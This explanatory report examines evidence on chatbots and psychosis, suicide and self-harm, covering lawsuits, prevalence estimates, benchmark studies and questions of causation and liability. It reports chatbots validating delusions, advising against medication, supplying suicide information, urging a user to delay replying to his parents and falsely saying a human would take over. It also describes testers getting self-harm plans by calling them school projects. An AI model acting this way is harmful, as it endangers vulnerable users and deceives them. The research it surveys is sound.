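Allan Brooks's belief that he had broken the world's encryption was grandiose. Augustin and colleagues, who include Morrin, give examples of the other two kinds. One man believed that a Gemini persona called Xia was his partner, and panicked when he thought she had gone. The chatbot replied, "You have reached me. I am right here." Another man asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother got angry that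 he had switched off their shared printer, ChatGPT suggested she was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance device.

The categories overlap. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the same project, instead lists spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or god-like AI, and romantic attachment. In many of the cases, people began with practical questions and gradually became fixated. The summary concludes that chatbots reinforce delusions, but finds no evidence that they cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have developed it.

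News reports are poor evidence of how common each theme is, because journalists choose stories that are dramatic and easy to tell. They are more likely to write about a man who thinks he has saved the world than one who is vaguely frightened of his neighbours. Few of the people had a published psychiatric assessment, and the claim that they had been healthy often came from them or their families. Shah and Morrin note that media cases tend to involve delusions and disturbed sleep without hallucinations. This could be a real feature of chatbot cases or a result of people who hear voices and speak incoherently being less likely to give interviews.

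### Young adults at raised risk

Clinical records and news reports mostly cover people who are already ill. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) reports a survey that looked at people who might become ill. In July 2025 the researchers recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific and analysed answers from 952. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. The 28% of the sample who scored 20 or more were classed as having elevated risk. Most of them will never develop psychosis, since the questionnaire only identifies people whom a clinician should assess.

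The elevated-risk group was no more likely to have tried generative AI, but its members used it more often:

| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% |
| Start six or more conversations on days they use it | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Typically spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% |

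The difference in session length could easily be due to chance, so these people don't seem especially prone to the very long conversations described in news reports. They did use chatbots differently. Higher scores correlated much more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it to learn things (0.14), and the elevated-risk group had about three times the odds of regarding a chatbot as a therapist.

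Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences involving AI, including paranoid thoughts about it and using it to confirm grandiose beliefs. Depending on the question, 13.3% to 30.7% of the elevated-risk group agreed. These figures are high, but the two questionnaires measure similar things. Someone who reports suspicious thoughts on the first will probably report suspicious thoughts about AI on the second, whether or not a chatbot influenced them. Participants were also surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether unusual experiences lead people to use chatbots or the reverse.

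### How a chatbot might contribute

Most writing on mechanisms is still theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot copies the user's way of speaking, builds on the user's personal story and agrees with it. They present this as a hypothesis and state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

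Validation has the most evidence. The UCSF and London transcripts both contain replies that supported a delusion, as do many of the 19 users' logs in Moore and colleagues' study. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, in Psychiatric News, reports that every version of ChatGPT tested responded inappropriately to psychotic statements at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable. The study of simulated users found that chatbots were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it, which may be how a developing delusion first appears in conversation. This evidence establishes that chatbots validate delusions, but the evidence that this makes people more ill comes mostly from simulations, such as Chandra and colleagues', and from patients' own accounts.

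A chatbot can harm people more directly by advising against treatment, even if it didn't create any of their beliefs. Stopping an antipsychotic is a well-known cause of relapse. In both the London case and the case of the 19-year-old, a chatbot advised against prescribed medicine, and the patient didn't take it as directed. Either man might have refused the medicine anyway, as many people with psychosis do.

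Isolation could matter because friends and relatives are usually the ones who question a strange idea. The London patient recalls ignoring his family, friends and doctors as he became more attached to the chatbot. But people who are becoming ill often withdraw anyway, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists withdrawal among the changes that may come before a crisis. The trials of moderate use found little sign that chatbots make the average person lonelier, but they can't rule out that effect in someone who is becoming ill.

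Lack of sleep is a known trigger for both mania and psychosis, and a chatbot is available all night. Ms A had lost sleep before both of her episodes, first through work and then through travel, so the chatbot can have caused only part of the problem. Mania also reduces the need for sleep, which makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT kept the London patient awake or he used it because he was already awake. Timestamps could help show which came first. UCSF and Stanford planned to start a study in 2026 that would compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, López González reports. If heavy night-time use usually begins before other symptoms, it would be more plausible as a cause.

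Pierre and colleagues also suspect that "deification", treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god, contributes to delusions. Their evidence is indirect. They cite research finding that people who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical and more eager to use it, and that people trusted a chatbot more if they thought it was intelligent. Their own patient fits this poorly, since she understood language models well. Belief in a god-like chatbot may also be part of the delusion, and so a sign of illness rather than a cause of it.

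## Suicide and self-harm in conversations with chatbots

Some people tell a chatbot that they want to die, and a few have died shortly after their last message to one. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Self-harm means deliberately hurting oneself, whether or not the person wants to die. (Anyone having such thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, at any hour.)

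A chatbot can respond to a suicidal user in very different ways:

- It can encourage suicide, by urging the user on or praising the decision.
- It can validate suicide, by treating it as a reasonable answer to the user's troubles.
- It can supply information that makes an attempt easier or more dangerous.
- It can discourage the user from telling other people.
- It can fail to intervene, and carry on with the conversation as if nothing were wrong.
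- It can help, for example by asking about the user's safety, suggesting a person or crisis service to contact, and giving reasons to wait.

Validation is the hardest of these to judge because counsellors do it too. A chatbot that says "that makes sense" could be accepting that someone is in pain, which is good practice, or that suicide is the solution, which is dangerous. Failing to intervene is the easiest to overlook because the chatbot's replies may look ordinary.

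### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, was messaging a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character moments before he died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. His mother sued Character.AI in October 2024. The timing makes those last messages important evidence, but it doesn't by itself show whether the chatbot encouraged him, misunderstood him or tried to stop him.

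Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the year before, and over thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant", according to his parents' lawsuit, which Fortune (2025) describes. The Los Angeles Times reports that the parents allege ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, including the one he used, and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also say that it drew him away from the people who could have supported him.

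OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a court filing that November, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. According to MLex (2025), a legal news service, Raine told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people and been ignored. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context.

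Both sides could be describing the same chats accurately. According to an account in the Oman Observer, ChatGPT repeatedly sent Raine helpline messages, especially when he asked for specific information. But when he felt that nobody had noticed his distress, it told him, "I see you." Near the end, it answered a technical question about his preparations and, in the same exchange, invited him to talk.

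The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in the account data, according to the Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's count is higher, possibly because it includes suggestions to talk to someone he trusted. The family's complaint also counts 377 messages flagged for self-harm (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). If OpenAI's count is close to 100, and each referral answered a different flagged message, nearly three-quarters of the flagged messages got no referral. However, automatic flags can be wrong, and even a good counsellor wouldn't repeat a phone number after every worrying sentence.

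The number of referrals matters less than what else the chatbot said. Giving a helpline number does little good if the chatbot then answers the dangerous question. Telling a boy to confide in someone he trusts is not much use if he has just said that he tried and they ignored him. He might have needed help finding another adult or saying more plainly what was wrong.

### Zane Shamblin

The most detailed public account of such a conversation concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate of Texas A&M University who died on 25 July 2025. His family's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "goaded" him to take his life. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from his last hours, and excerpts from the months before, for CNN's *You're not rushing. You're just ready*.

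At first ChatGPT was helpful. When Shamblin mentioned in January 2024 that he had talked to his father about finding a therapist, it encouraged him to follow through. His family says the relationship changed late that year, after OpenAI released a model that remembered details from earlier chats. By summer 2025 he was telling ChatGPT that he used AI apps from 11 in the morning until 3 at night. He had also become withdrawn, and his parents had been worried about him since the previous autumn.

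He first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June. ChatGPT replied with a long message that affirmed his anger and tiredness and, deep in the text, suggested calling the 988 helpline. Later that month, police checked on him at his parents' request. The next day he asked how soon he should answer his parents' texts, and ChatGPT told him, "You don't owe them immediacy." But in July it offered to help him write them a short message, because hearing from him might matter to them.

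His final conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than four and a half hours, and he spoke openly about his plans. ChatGPT mostly affirmed him, and at one point wrote, "I'm not here to stop you." It also occasionally suggested that he could change his mind, and told him he wouldn't be weak for staying. It gave him a helpline number only near the end, after falsely saying that a human would take over, and it praised him again in its last message.

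During that one night, ChatGPT encouraged and validated him, failed to intervene for a long time, and made some attempts to help. It sometimes gave him reasons to live, which quoting only its worst messages would leave out, but counting only the helpful ones could make the conversation look much safer than it was. The order of the messages also matters, since praise that follows a helpline number may cancel out any benefit of giving the number. OpenAI told CNN that it was reviewing the case and had updated ChatGPT's default model that October to respond better to distress.

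### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law, say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, steered him towards philosophy until he came to believe that living meant suffering and that dying would set him free.

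The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) gives more details from the complaint. The conversations changed after Habib mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. In late March he expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. According to the complaint, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. It also allegedly agreed later to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

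In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count is weak evidence on its own, because any long conversation about ancient ethics would use those words. ChatGPT's answer when he asked whether he should die is far more important. If the account of the scheduled posts is accurate, ChatGPT also clearly failed to intervene, because he had already told it about his suicidal thoughts.

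Unlike in Raine's and Shamblin's cases, neither Habib's family nor the police knew of any earlier problems. But teenagers can hide distress from their parents, so he may already have been unwell before the conversations began.

### How many users show signs of crisis

The best figures on how many people talk to chatbots about suicide come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of ChatGPT's users who show signs of three kinds of problem in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society, and more than a billion by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

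| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the shares haven't changed since October 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gave a new number of users but no new shares. Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once.

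To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in conversation and used a detection system to flag matching chats. The company warns that this is difficult because such conversations are so rare. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million mention plans for suicide. A detector that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would flag 1,899 people, or 0.19%, more than half of them wrongly. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more people who do mention such plans. OpenAI doesn't give its system's error rates, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.15%.

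The figure also leaves out people who only hint at suicide, since it counts explicit indicators. But it might include some people who are writing fiction or are worried about a friend. Because it covers a single week, the number of people affected over a year must be larger.

Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, so these estimates don't show that ChatGPT causes such thoughts. They also don't show how many people got a bad answer. In October 2025, OpenAI's newest model met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that its models were likely to handle badly, so applying the 9% failure rate to 1.2 million people would not give the number who got a harmful reply each week.

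### Teenagers

Teenagers and young adults often ask chatbots for support. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had used AI for mental health advice. Common Sense Media, a child-safety charity quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says that about 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion, but this is a much broader measure because it would include someone who tried one once out of curiosity.

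Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as 13-year-olds. Fortune reports that ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour, but gave detailed plans for self-injury, drug use or extreme dieting when they said the information was for a presentation or school project. With little prompting, it also wrote suicide letters to parents, siblings and friends. The researchers were trying to get harmful answers, so the test shows what a determined teenager could obtain but doesn't show what most teenagers see.

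Raine, Shamblin and Habib all started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Their early conversations would have given a parent no reason to worry, and no single message marked the change from homework help to something else.

### Answers to single questions

Most tests of chatbots use one message with a clear sign of danger, and Peart and colleagues summarise several of them. McBain and others asked chatbots 30 suicide-related questions with different levels of risk. The models consistently avoided direct answers to high-risk questions, but below that level they did not become more cautious as the risk increased. This suggests that they detected the most obvious dangers but did not make the finer distinctions a clinician would.

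Chatbots have more difficulty with messages that only imply suicidal thoughts. Moore and others wrote short messages as if from people with common mental health symptoms, including a man who says he has lost his job and then asks a factual question that could help him plan a suicide. On average, models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the messages, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists. In another test, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but to only 51.9% of implicit ones.

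Even experts disagree about the best answer. Jafari and others asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies, and the psychiatrists agreed poorly because some put safety first while others cared more about keeping the person engaged or about cultural context. When clinicians rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 90% on one of these tests therefore means that the model satisfied a particular group of experts, and another group might have scored it very differently.

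### Longer conversations

Testing a whole conversation can reveal failures that a single question misses. Liu and others gave three assistants the same user messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when all the messages came in one prompt, but in 50.0% when they came as a five-turn conversation and 41.7% when they came separately. The single prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, which may account for some of the difference.

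Peart and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They wrote a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday things, such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend. Three mental health support workers helped them write five signs of distress for each of nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. In a mild depression scenario, for example, the user apologises for being slow and mentions not sleeping well. They either put all five signs in the last message or spread them across the conversation, one every five turns, and kept everything else the same.

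Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario. Their answers ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. Where the two disagreed, the researchers used the less demanding answer. They ran more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026 and had another AI model classify the final replies. The table shows how often each chatbot met the support workers' standard.

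| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Every model responded more weakly when the signs were spread out, although the support workers wanted almost the same response either way. The 3% for GPT-5.5 leaves out its weaker responses. The model suggested some kind of support in 71% of those conversations, but the support workers wanted something stronger in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 did much worse and didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of conversations.

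None of the signs mentioned a plan for suicide, so the experiment tested whether the models could detect that someone was struggling, not how they handled an emergency. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts and other safeguards that companies add to their products. A version of Claude classified the replies, which might cast doubt on the Claude results, but one of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with almost all of them.

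A bigger limitation is that the researchers scored only the last reply. A chatbot that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 11 but didn't repeat the advice at turn 21 would have failed. *DistressBench* (2026), another test of how models support people in crisis, also scores the last reply. When its researchers tried giving credit for anything the model had done earlier in the conversation, the share of criteria met rose by 13.5 percentage points. A similar effect in Peart and colleagues' experiment would explain only part of GPT-5.5's drop from 59% to 3%.

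Other tests find that chatbots do worse in longer conversations, but most can't show why. In *DistressBench*, models scored 0.685 on multi-turn tasks and 0.742 on single-turn ones, though the longer tasks may just have been harder. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) simulated therapy with AI-generated patients. The chatbots got worse as conversations went on and when patients had severe symptoms, and larger models weren't reliably better.

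Chatbots have improved somewhat. Peart and colleagues describe 15-turn simulations by Wei and others in which the user hinted at suicide in ways that only made sense with some cultural knowledge. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

Professionals also miss signs of danger. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. The study included only people who died, so it can't show how often such judgements are right, but it shows that a chatbot can't be expected to recognise every suicidal user from a few remarks.

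### Whether the chatbot should keep talking

The Habib family's complaint criticises ChatGPT for not ending the conversation. Kuznia and colleagues report that the Shamblins want a court to make OpenAI end chats automatically when users discuss suicide. Ending chats this way would stop a chatbot from encouraging someone for hours, as ChatGPT allegedly did with the Shamblins' son.

But ending a conversation can also harm the user. Judd, Vaz and Paeth (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of suicide risk. They consider this contrary to good clinical practice, because someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may feel dismissed or abandoned and stop looking for help.

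Researchers therefore disagree about which behaviour to count as a failure. In another study that Peart and colleagues describe, the researchers were concerned that 14% of replies encouraged the user to keep talking to the chatbot after several disclosures of suicide risk. Judd and colleagues might see some of those replies as good practice. I think whether such a reply is good depends mostly on what the chatbot does next. It can keep talking while refusing to give dangerous information and helping the user contact somebody, and a user who feels listened to may be more willing to make the call. A chatbot that can't reliably do this should probably give the user a way to reach a person and then end the conversation.

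Clinicians, suicide prevention experts and AI developers designed *VERA-MH* (2026) to test only whether chatbots are safe for people with suicidal thoughts. That is a sensible place to start, but a chatbot could do well on such a test without making a suicidal person feel better.

### Evidence that chatbots help

People often turn to chatbots because other help is hard to get. In a survey of more than 14,000 people about community mental health services in England, 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited for care. Chatbots answer immediately, which many people seem to value.

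A survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues summarise, asked about both benefits and harms. In late 2025, 37% said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, which is about 740 people. Their answers, with approximate numbers of people, were:

| What users said | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| They found it beneficial | 66% | 490 |
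| It helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis | 20% | 150 |
| It gave them harmful information about suicide | 11% | 80 |
| It triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide | 9% | 65 |

About twice as many people said a chatbot had helped them avoid a crisis as said it had triggered suicidal or self-harming thoughts. This doesn't mean that chatbots prevent twice as much harm as they cause. The crisis might have been a panic attack. Someone who got through it with a chatbot might have done so without one, and some of those who blamed a chatbot for their thoughts might have had them anyway. The same person could have reported both, and a survey can't include anyone who has died.

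Some people say a chatbot stopped them from being suicidal. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Three per cent, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as those of people who say a chatbot harmed them, but they have similar weaknesses. Nobody can know what would have happened without Replika, and students who had a bad experience may have stopped using it before the survey.

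Talking to a chatbot could plausibly help. According to research cited by Peart and colleagues, people in controlled studies rated AI-written replies as more empathetic than human ones. In another experiment, people who thought a virtual interviewer was fully automated were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who thought a person was involved. But an empathetic reply doesn't necessarily improve someone's mental health. In the four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots, warmth made no measurable difference to depression or anxiety.

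Confiding in a chatbot can also be dangerous. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without ChatGPT, she might have told one of them, or nobody. The people in her life could have stayed with her or taken her to hospital, which ChatGPT could not do.

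The evidence of benefit is stronger for chatbots built for therapy than for general-purpose ones. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use the chatbot Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among those who used Therabot, and because assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of an effect than a survey could provide.

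However, people on a waiting list know that they aren't getting treatment, so some of the difference may come from hope or attention rather than anything particular to Therabot. Staff also monitored its conversations, which doesn't happen for most people who talk to ChatGPT. Suicide attempts are too rare for a trial of 210 people to show whether a chatbot prevents them.

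## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A chatbot caused a suicide only if the person would not have died at that point without what it wrote. Someone it encouraged might have died anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so researchers compare large groups of people, while courts weigh the evidence about one person. Researchers and courts can therefore reach different conclusions. For example, if chatbots prevented as many suicides as they caused, the suicide rate would stay the same, but the families of the people who died because of a chatbot would still have good legal cases.

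Whether the chatbot caused the harm also depends on what it is compared with. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, reports that Zane Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT as it was after the upgrade to GPT-4o. For their claim, the relevant comparison is with a safer version of ChatGPT. By that comparison, ChatGPT could have caused his death even if it was better for him than no chatbot at all.

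### How many suicides to expect anyway

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 after adjusting for age, as the International Association for Suicide Prevention reports in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at roughly the global rate, the number of deaths would be:

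expected suicides per year = 800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

That is nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* describes a similar calculation by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He started with 15,000 suicides a week worldwide, assumed that 10% of those people talked to ChatGPT, and got 1,500. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, nationality and health.

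If one in ten of the 72,000 told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts in their last weeks, 7,200 families a year could find such a conversation on a relative's phone, again without ChatGPT having any effect. A few dozen lawsuits therefore can't show that ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), mistakenly treats OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis as evidence of "a direct or indirect causal link".

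The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it raised its users' suicide rate by 5%, 3,600 more people would die each year. National statistics might not reveal those deaths, or a similar number that ChatGPT had prevented, because they would be spread across many countries where suicide rates also change for other reasons.

We can also infer very little about the cause of a particular death from the expected number of deaths. Many people die of heart failure every day, but a man whose heart stopped may still have been poisoned.

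### When illness leads to heavy use

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect produced the supposed cause, as when people use chatbots heavily because they are already ill.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and no effect on any of them. Of these users, 10,000 are in a severe mental health crisis. Half of those in crisis use the chatbot heavily, compared with 5% of everyone else. Over a year, one in 200 of the people in crisis dies by suicide, compared with one in 25,000 of the others.

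| | Heavy users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Not in crisis | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| Suicides in a year | 27 | 63 |
| Suicides per 100,000 | 50 | 6.6 |

Heavy users die at about 7.5 times the rate of other users, only because more of them were already in crisis. Researchers who knew who was in crisis could avoid wrongly blaming the chatbot by comparing only those people, since 25 out of 5,000 die among both heavy users and other users. In practice, a crisis often goes unrecorded until the person asks for help.

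Separating cause from effect is just as hard in a single case. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who shared intense delusions with ChatGPT. He alleges that it deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. As with the patients in the clinical reports, his illness alone could explain why he got worse, but ChatGPT's replies may have contributed.

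### Which cases become public

A death usually leads to a lawsuit only if the family gets into the person's account, finds alarming chatbot replies, and finds a lawyer who will take the case. Families have no reason to sue when a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend. Papers attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) show that the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented the people who first asked for their cases against OpenAI to be handled together. Lawyers at these organisations have good reason to choose the clients with the most damaging chat logs.

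Publicity also leads people to find more cases. A mother who reads about Adam Raine may look through her own son's chats, which she wouldn't have thought to do two years earlier. The number of lawsuits can therefore grow quickly even if the number of people harmed stays the same.

This selection makes it hard to estimate how common the harm is. It matters much less in an individual case, because how the lawyers found the family doesn't affect whether ChatGPT talked someone into suicide.

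### What transcripts add

A transcript can show whether suicidal thoughts or heavy use came first, who raised the subject of suicide, and whether the chatbot supplied information that the person didn't have. It can also show a person's plans changing. Suppose a man writes that he will tell his sister about his suicidal thoughts that evening, the chatbot advises him not to, and he agrees. This is strong evidence that the chatbot affected a decision that might have saved him. If he had instead announced a settled plan and received a sympathetic reply, the reply might be just as appalling, but it would be much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused his death.

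Transcripts leave out whatever the person didn't type, such as a quarrel that afternoon or how much they had been drinking. They also can't show how the person would have responded to a different reply. Experts could give the same messages to a safer model, much as journalists did with Allan Brooks's conversation. That could prove a better reply was possible, but not that it would have changed the outcome.

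### Studies that could settle it

Researchers could learn much more by linking chatbot use to hospital and death records, with privacy protections. They could compare each person's use in the week before a suicide attempt with the same person's use in earlier weeks. This would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a long-standing illness, but not the effect of a crisis that began that week and led to both heavy use and the attempt.

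Model updates can help researchers test for reverse causation, because companies release them on dates unrelated to any one user's state of mind. If suicide attempts rose among users just after an update but not among other people, reverse causation would be an unlikely explanation.

Any effect of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on suicides would be hard to detect, because the update was fully in place for only about three days. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users that spring, judging by figures in the petition to San Francisco Superior Court, so about 370 of them would be expected to die by suicide in three days. That number could easily vary by 38 in either direction by chance, so the update would have had to raise the suicide rate by about 10% for researchers to notice, even with perfect records. A lasting change, such as the introduction of memory, would be easier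 to study.

The best evidence would come from a randomised trial. A company could give half its users the existing chatbot and the other half a version that it expects to handle distress better, so nobody would get anything worse than they already had. The trial would have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in suicides, it would need approximately:

people in each group = 1,490 / yearly rate = 1,490 / 0.00009 ≈ 17 million

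WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. If researchers counted attempts instead, the yearly rate would be about 20 times higher and they would need only around 830,000 people in each group. ChatGPT has enough users for either trial, but OpenAI would also have to find out what happened to the participants. The trial would show whether the safer version prevents suicides, and therefore whether the faults it corrects had been causing deaths. It wouldn't test whether people would be better off without chatbots.

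### What families have to prove

Courts have to decide cases before anyone has done these studies. In an American civil case, the family generally has to prove that its claims are more likely than not true. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal trials.

The family first has to prove cause in fact. The traditional test is whether the death would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. California juries usually consider whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning it contributed more than trivially. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so a history of depression doesn't automatically defeat a claim. But conduct generally isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

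If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 5% and prevented no deaths, it would have caused 3,600 of 75,600 suicides, or about 5%. It would have to more than double the rate to be more likely than not the cause of a typical user's suicide. But the cases that lead to lawsuits aren't typical, and a chat transcript can show that ChatGPT was far more likely to have caused a particular death than it was on average.

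The family usually also has to show that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not the particular person's death. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans, so it can't easily argue that later harm to suicidal users was unforeseeable. Mathias Habib died after the estimate was published. The Raine and Shamblin families will need earlier evidence of what the company knew, because those deaths came before it.

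### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between someone else's wrongdoing and the death, though there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent person could be liable if their negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the victim understood the act and could have resisted. This makes some families' cases harder, because the company can more easily argue that the decision was their relative's own if the relative discussed the plan calmly with the chatbot.

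Another exception applies to institutions with a duty to prevent suicide, such as psychiatric hospitals. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend this duty to pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man. An AI company could argue that its chatbot has even less responsibility than a pastor. That defence might work if the chatbot had merely failed to help. But many of the families allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or supplied dangerous information, and a pastor who had done that would have had a much weaker defence.

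### A product, a service or speech

If a chatbot is a product, its maker can be strictly liable for a defect that caused harm, even if the maker took reasonable care. If the chatbot is a service, the family generally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

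Courts have disagreed about whether social media is a product or a service. In 2023, a California court held that Facebook was more like a service. The same year, a federal court declined to classify whole platforms and considered their features one by one.

Under product liability, the family still has to prove that a particular defect caused the death. This can be difficult because nobody programmed the individual replies. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words. The families suing OpenAI therefore focus on choices the company made. Their petition lists ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations.

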